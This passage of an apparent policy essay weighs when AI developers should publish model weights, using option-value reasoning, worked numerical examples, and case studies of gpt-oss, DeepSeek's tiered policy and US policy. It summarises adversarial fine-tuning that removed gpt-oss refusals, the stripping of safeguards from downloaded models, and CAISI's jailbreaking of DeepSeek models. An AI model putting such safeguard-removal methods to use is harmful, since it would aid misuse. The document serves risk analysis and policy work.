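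More uncertainty doesn't always favour more precaution. Pindyck modelled a case where the future damage from pollution is uncertain and the cost of cutting emissions is entirely sunk. He found that society should wait to cut emissions until the damage exceeds the usual cost-benefit threshold by a certain factor, which grows with the uncertainty. Saphores and Carr instead modelled uncertainty about the environment itself. They found no simple effect when this uncertainty was small, but concluded that society should cut emissions immediately when it was large enough. Anyone who argues that uncertainty favours withholding weights therefore needs to say what the uncertainty is about.

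Publishing weights is like emitting a gas, because it can't be undone. Withholding them can also be irreversible, like spending money on pollution control, if it causes losses that a later release can't repair. In the invented example, a 10 per cent chance that waiting a year would cause a permanent loss of 50 is an expected loss of 5, which cancels the advantage of waiting. As with lock-in generally, a law that binds every developer is more likely than one developer's choice to cause a loss that large.

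Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues more broadly that every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, nobody will have the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly people describe it, and most decisions involve what Sunstein calls "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

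This matters for the precautionary principle, which says that people should guard against serious dangers before they have proof. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies the principle to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Sunstein objects that precautions can also cause irreversible harm. For example, cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own permanent risks. A rule that forbids every irreversible risk could therefore forbid both taking a precaution and not taking it.

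Sunstein also thinks that finality matters little unless the harm is serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but too minor to need a special principle against it. American courts similarly require harm to be both irreparable and serious before they grant a preliminary injunction, which stops someone from acting until a case is decided. Publishing a small model that corrects spelling is just as final as publishing one that can design a pathogen, but only the second calls for much hesitation.

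Irreversible losses on both sides can still be unequal. Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible cost of reducing emissions because he compares the size and likelihood of the losses. People have to compare a permanent release with a permanent loss from withholding in the same way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree, based on how far a decision's effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them if they tried. By that standard, the effects of publishing a file may fade within a few years even if the file lasts forever, while the effects of a restriction may last for decades after it is lifted.

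### What a developer must show besides finality

A developer that wants to justify waiting has to show that the possible harm is large enough. In the example, publishing now is worth 14 minus the expected harm, and the best choice depends on the chance that the model is dangerous:

- Below 4.4 per cent, publishing now is best, even though it is irreversible.
- Between 4.4 and 14 per cent, publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still.
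- Above 14 per cent, publishing now would do more harm than good on average, so a developer should not do it whether or not it expects to learn anything.

Option value changes the decision to publish today only in the middle range. Outside that range, comparing expected benefits with expected harms leads to the same decision. An estimate of the danger is therefore often more useful than another argument about publication being irreversible.

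Evidence from environmental economics is mixed on how much option value matters in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Option value was much more important in a small survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa. They valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement on average. Neither study is strong evidence about AI, but they show that option value can range from a minor correction to most of the estimated value.

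The developer also has to show that it will learn something useful. It can do this by naming the tests it plans to run, when it expects results, and which results would lead it to publish. If no result would change its mind, it has already decided to withhold, and option value can't justify the delay.

An irreversible step justifies more testing beforehand than a reversible one. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, model a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. If she can return the new product, she investigates it less before choosing, and she decides sooner when the return fee is small. When the fee is high, she is more inclined to choose the familiar product. By the same reasoning, a developer needs stronger evidence to publish weights than to launch the same model as a hosted service,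 which it can still withdraw.

Finally, for waiting to work, the weights must stay secret, rivals must not make the delay pointless, and someone must still be willing and free to publish a safe model at the end. A developer with poor security and no plan to publish could be right about the danger and still have a weak case for waiting.

### Limits of the calculation

The calculation works best when people can roughly estimate the harms, which they cannot do for the worst ones. Suppose that publishing the model also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 100,000, which no test could rule out. This would add 100 to the expected harm, and the best choice would be never to publish. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, it would add only 1. Publishing now would then be worth 3 and waiting 8.1, so the original advice to wait would stand. The best choice depends on which chance is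 right, but no laboratory trial or record of past releases can distinguish between them.

The OECD chapter notes that waiting may still help in such cases by revealing something about the probabilities. But if a year of testing can't reveal anything about a catastrophe, fear of that catastrophe is a reason to withhold the weights indefinitely or until defences improve, not to wait a year for results. Opponents of withholding can also point to a catastrophe, such as a small group gaining permanent control over advanced AI, whose probability is just as hard to estimate. Including only one of these catastrophes in the calculation would decide the result in advance.

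Adding everything up also hides who gains and who loses. The benefits of publication may go to companies and researchers, while the harm falls on people who never used the model. Giving some people's gains or losses more weight can account for this, but the arithmetic doesn't show which weights are fair. If each unit of harm counts double, publishing now is worth −6 and waiting is still worth 9. If each unit of benefit counts double instead, perhaps because it goes to people who can't afford hosted models, publishing now and waiting are both worth 18.

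Some losses may not belong on the same scale. Sunstein distinguishes option value from another meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species, he argues, don't value it the way they value money, and no sum would replace it. Money also can't make up for a death in an attack, or for the harm to someone whose face appears in fabricated sexual images. A developer can still compare its choices, but it should describe such losses separately instead of relying on a single total.

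The decision-maker may also gain from a particular answer. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private decision-makers invest more in developing an environmental resource than is best for society. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from its model would value publishing now at 13 and waiting at 9, so it would publish. A company that sells hosted access has the opposite bias. If keeping the weights private for a year earned it an extra 6, it would prefer to wait even if it learned nothing, because it would get only 4 by publishing.

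Either company would probably run the tests and choose the figures itself, and it could reverse the result by changing them slightly. With a 4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.6. At 5 per cent, publishing now is worth 9 and waiting 9.5.

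## Release terms that keep choices open

The worked example compared publishing now with waiting a year or never publishing, but a developer has other choices. It can offer the model in a form it can still withdraw, remove dangerous abilities before anyone downloads the file, or commit to a date. In the table, "release" means harm that nobody can undo once the weights are public, and "withholding" means lasting losses that build up while the weights are private.

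| Terms | Irreversible loss they reduce | Main cost | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access first, weights later | Release, and part of withholding | Work that needs the weights has to wait | The developer never publishes, or the weights leak |
| Downloads for verified researchers | Withholding | Checking applicants and their security | One recipient passes the file on |
| Worst-case testing | Release | Expert staff and a delay of weeks | Attackers later find better methods |
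| Safeguards built into the weights | Release | The model loses some useful knowledge | Users supply the missing knowledge |
| Publication behind the frontier or by a fixed date | Withholding | The developer gives away a product it could sell | The date slips, or comes before the model is safe |
| Tiers based on ability | Both | Every advanced model needs a review | The tiers measure the wrong thing, or the developer drops them |

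### Hosted access first, weights later

A developer can run a model as a hosted service for some weeks or months, then publish the weights if nothing has gone badly wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025 to show what this protects against. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but not the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

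The interval between launching a model and publishing its weights can be very short. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, about a week later. A week may be long enough to notice a fault that appears in ordinary conversation, as GPT-4o's did, but it is too short to learn much about criminal use. A provider has to spot suspicious patterns across many accounts, and some users will wait for the weights before they attempt a crime.

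Hosted use also can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model, though a hosted fine-tuning service can show part of it. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used such services to show that fine-tuning brings out harmful behaviour. A developer could open one before publication and close it if the results were alarming. Good results would be less informative than bad ones, because the provider limits which data and methods customers can use. Only publication reveals what thousands of people do with unlimited fine-tuning, and even then the developer has to rely on someone reporting it.

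The interval before publication can be useful even if the developer learns nothing about its model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the model in August 2026. The warnings gave those organisations a chance to make repairs before attackers got the weights, but they could only cover flaws known at the time. Two months after the release, researchers got the same model to turn new Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

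Some developers may want to give researchers more than hosted access without publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* recommends letting only credentialed researchers download the weights of models that are too dangerous to publish but have clear scientific value. Its examples are dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of medical and genetic data whose administrators check who applies and how they will protect the files. For everyone else, it suggests sandboxes, closed environments where people can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

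A developer can shut down a sandbox but can't recall downloaded weights, even from someone it trusts. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Even a low risk per person adds up. If 200 researchers hold a file and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent (1 − 0.995^200). Limiting downloads to verified people therefore works better for models whose publication would be regrettable than for those where it would be disastrous.

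### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

On 11 July 2025, days before the planned launch of gpt-oss, Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* reports that OpenAI had already postponed the model about a month earlier. Aidan Clark, who led the team, wrote that OpenAI wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis", so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a strong competitor, on the day of the announcement. Gizmodo reported speculation that OpenAI feared the comparison, but found no confirmation.

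OpenAI described the tests in its paper on the worst-case risks of open-weight models. The researchers stopped the model from refusing and also trained it to be better at harmful work, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. For biology, they rewarded it for good answers to tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

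The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold in both areas. It might have increased biological ability slightly compared with other open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after announcing the delay.

A delay that short sacrifices little benefit, so even a mediocre test can justify it. In the worked example, waiting a year for the less accurate of the two imperfect tests was worth 3.6, less than the 4 from publishing at once. If the same test takes 25 days, the developer loses only about 0.3 in first-year benefit, and waiting is worth 6.4. Developers should usually run any informative test that takes a few weeks, even if they doubt that a year of study would be worthwhile.

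OpenAI's test is harder to accept as a general standard. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the company judged gpt-oss partly by whether it was substantially more dangerous than existing models, which they call a "moving target". OpenAI also set its own threshold and made the final decision without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests, so a careful developer may pay for testing while the same capabilities become public anyway.

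Özcan and colleagues also note that people have made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to publish, because OpenAI assumed in its test that someone would remove the safeguards. The test result would look worse if an outsider produced a version much more capable of harm than OpenAI's own. Few attackers in 2025 could match OpenAI's skill in training models, so the test probably overstated what most of them could do, but that gap will shrink as better methods spread.

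### Safeguards meant to survive a download

Users can easily remove ordinary safeguards from a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so researchers are trying to make removal slow and expensive.

One approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training data for documents that might teach the biology needed for a weapon, and used a classifier to decide which to remove. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and attacked them by fine-tuning on text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Filtering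 did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects.

The models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it, so an attacker with the right scientific papers could get around some of the protection. The models were also small, and the larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters. A larger model may be able to learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

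Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, although it removed many harmless documents. Several other teams have reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering. But researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so success seems to depend on the details. O'Brien and Casper co-wrote both papers, so the later one is not an independent check on the earlier results.

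Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of knowledge. It does much less to stop a model from being abusive, because abuse takes little specialised knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and nobody has shown how to remove the skills attackers need without damaging those defenders need. Filtering may therefore help most in biology, where defences also take longest to build.

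Modular training lets a developer confine dangerous knowledge to a separable part of the model and leave that part out of the public version, rather than discard the knowledge entirely. The company AE Studio and Anthropic published research on this approach in 2026. Igor Shilov and colleagues had tested a related method in late 2025, in research connected with Anthropic. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and let the biology articles change only a reserved set of parameters, which they then disabled. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a trained model. This result may not hold for weapons knowledge in a large model.

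If the method works at scale, one expensive training run could produce a full model for trusted laboratories and a reduced one for the public. The developer could publish the missing part later if defences improved, but it would still have to guard the full version against theft.

Developers have also begun to reduce specific abilities in models they publish. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, while Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent's approach leaves other uses open to everyone, but it protects people only if outsiders can't easily train the missing ability back in.

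### Release behind the frontier or by a fixed date

A developer can also wait until it has a better model, then publish the old one. If rivals have caught up by then, the release adds little danger. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed making such releases a condition of an antitrust safe harbour. Leading American AI companies want this legal protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of forming a cartel. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

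The proposal's main purpose is to compete with China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. The Manhattan Institute argues that American companies publish weights too irregularly for developers to plan around. It also expects regular releases to lower prices.

A model published under this scheme must be good enough to draw users away from Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without giving away too much of the company's technology. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models may meet all three conditions. A long delay lowers the added danger but makes the model less attractive. In cybersecurity, for example, a model published a year after its hosted launch would probably be behind the best open-weight models, which trail closed ones by about half a year. A model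 published after three months would be more useful but could give attackers a new ability several months early.

A commitment to publish by a set date answers part of the lock-in objection. The developer makes it before spending years profiting from the closed model, and outsiders can see when it is broken. But a date achieves little if nothing happens to a company that misses it, as Musk's unkept promise to open Grok 3 shows. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, a company that refused to publish could lose its antitrust protection, which gives it a reason to comply as long as it values that protection.

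The commitment has much less effect on who controls the most capable models. Companies would publish capable models below the frontier but could keep their best ones private, and the safe harbour would make it easier for the few leaders to work together. The risk evaluation also lets a reluctant company avoid publishing, especially if it can influence the evaluator. Removing the evaluation would be worse, because the company might then have to publish a model irreversibly on a date chosen before anyone knew how dangerous it was. A fairer arrangement would make the date binding unless an outside evaluator objects, and require the evaluator to reassess the model after a set period.

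### Tiered rules and DeepSeek's vanished policy

Tiered rules make weaker models easy to publish and require more evidence for stronger ones. DeepSeek, one of the most prominent publishers of open weights, posted such a policy on its website on 3 December 2026. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek applies three tiers in each area, according to *The Open-Source AI Revolution Is Starting to Hit a Wall* (Dellinger, 2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

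| Tier | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight models, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | The L2 analysis must also show a sufficient margin of safety, recorded in writing |

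*DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that DeepSeek must also consider staged release before it publishes an L2 model's weights. The approving committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as security, law and product, and it may invite outside experts.

The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet Guancha (观察者网), which relied on copies that readers had saved. It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The policy also affirmed DeepSeek's commitment to open weights, so the two statements are compatible. But outsiders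 who relied on Liang's remark would have had to revise their expectations when the policy appeared in December, and perhaps again when it was removed.

One strength of the policy is that DeepSeek would assess the downloadable weights separately from the hosted service and, before publishing any model, test it without the service's safeguards. Testing with those safeguards on would reveal little about the weights an attacker downloads, which don't include them.

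A more serious weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other developers have done. If a careless rival publishes a dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model with the same dangerous ability falls into L1. Likewise, if American companies make a large advance, a model that was in L3 can drop to L2 without becoming any safer. Like any measure of marginal risk, the tiers therefore let total danger grow with each release. The red lines could correct this if they describe fixed levels of harm. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek took them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that considers what a model can do, where it will run and who might misuse it. But DeepSeek's policy requires this analysis only for L2 and L3, and the record that justifies an L3 release is internal.

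*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers that outsiders would help set. Government AI safety institutes would define thresholds for specific threats, with help from experts in fields such as biology and infrastructure. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about the model's safety to evidence. Involving outsiders would make it harder for a company to adjust the standard to suit its next product. Setting the thresholds would take time, however, because formal international standards develop much more slowly than AI models and the institutes have different priorities.

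*Beyond the Binary* admits that some future models may be too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It calls this a natural consequence of a strong safety policy. According to the lock-in argument, this loss of access is the main danger of such a policy, because the top tier could become permanently closed. Regular reassessment would reduce that risk.

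### Two default rules

Tests will often fail to settle whether a model is dangerous, so a default rule must decide whether it is released. Under the two-part test Buytaert proposes for governments, the developer could publish the model. Under the rule in *Beyond the Binary*, it would stay private. Buytaert defines the catastrophic harm that would justify blocking a release as mass deaths or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse.

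Buytaert would combine his rule with duties for everyone who controls some part of an AI system. Model developers would have to test their models, hosting sites would check where files came from, and companies that build products would limit what the model can do without human approval. He compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for cars, require drivers to pass a test, and can take away a bar's licence. These duties would work well for a company that builds a customer service tool, but would do less against someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, because that person controls both the model and everything connected to it.

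The invented figures from the worked example show how each rule can go wrong. Publishing was worth 14 minus the expected harm, and a dangerous model caused harm of 100. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. Few people would call that clear evidence of catastrophe, so Buytaert's rule would allow publication even though it is worth 14 − 30 = −16. If the chance is only 1 per cent but no test can demonstrate safety, the opposite rule would keep the model private and forgo a gain of 14 − 1 = 13.

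A government should therefore distrust any default that ignores how likely the danger is. In the example, waiting a year was better than publishing at once if the chance of danger was above 4.4 per cent, but permanent withholding was better than publishing at once only above 14 per cent. A presumption in favour of withholding is thus easier to defend if it is temporary. Withholding weights "until testing shows safety" could continue indefinitely, because a developer can always imagine another attack that it hasn't tried.

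A default also applies to many models, so rare mistakes add up. If a government lets developers publish 50 models and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 39 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). Blocking all 50 by default would avoid that risk but hold back about 50 safe models. A sensible compromise is to allow publication by default for most models and require testing first only for those whose abilities could plausibly cause mass deaths. Buytaert's condition that blocking a release must reduce the danger is useful under either default, since a national ban achieves little if an equivalent model is already available abroad.

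### American policy since the NTIA report

The United States has so far mostly allowed publication by default. In a 2024 report prepared under a 2023 executive order from President Joe Biden, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, but too little to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against defined thresholds, and be prepared to act if one was crossed.

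The NTIA's approach kept the government's choice open for future models, but not for those that developers published in the meantime. The NTIA warned that evidence of danger may come only after a release. Its approach therefore works best if danger increases gradually, so that a mildly harmful release gives warning before a disastrous one.

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, including its reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models but also asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate advanced AI systems, so some monitoring continued. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI used common techniques to bypass AI models' safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly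 malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison. The result could warn users, but attackers could still get the model because its weights were already public.

In the summer of 2026, officials considered measures against Chinese open-weight models, but in November the Commerce Department repealed its unused export control on weights. A government can reverse such decisions fairly quickly. Trump ended Biden's order with his signature, and a later president could restore its requirements the same way. But new requirements would apply only to future releases, and models already published would still be available.

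This is a reason to have at least a temporary rule before models become dangerous, but it doesn't justify every restriction. Repealing a restriction lets developers publish old weights, but it can't revive a business that failed or make up for research that nobody did while the rule applied. A restriction that expires after two years unless legislators renew it would limit those losses. Legislators might still renew it out of habit, so the law should also require the government to publish the evidence for keeping it.
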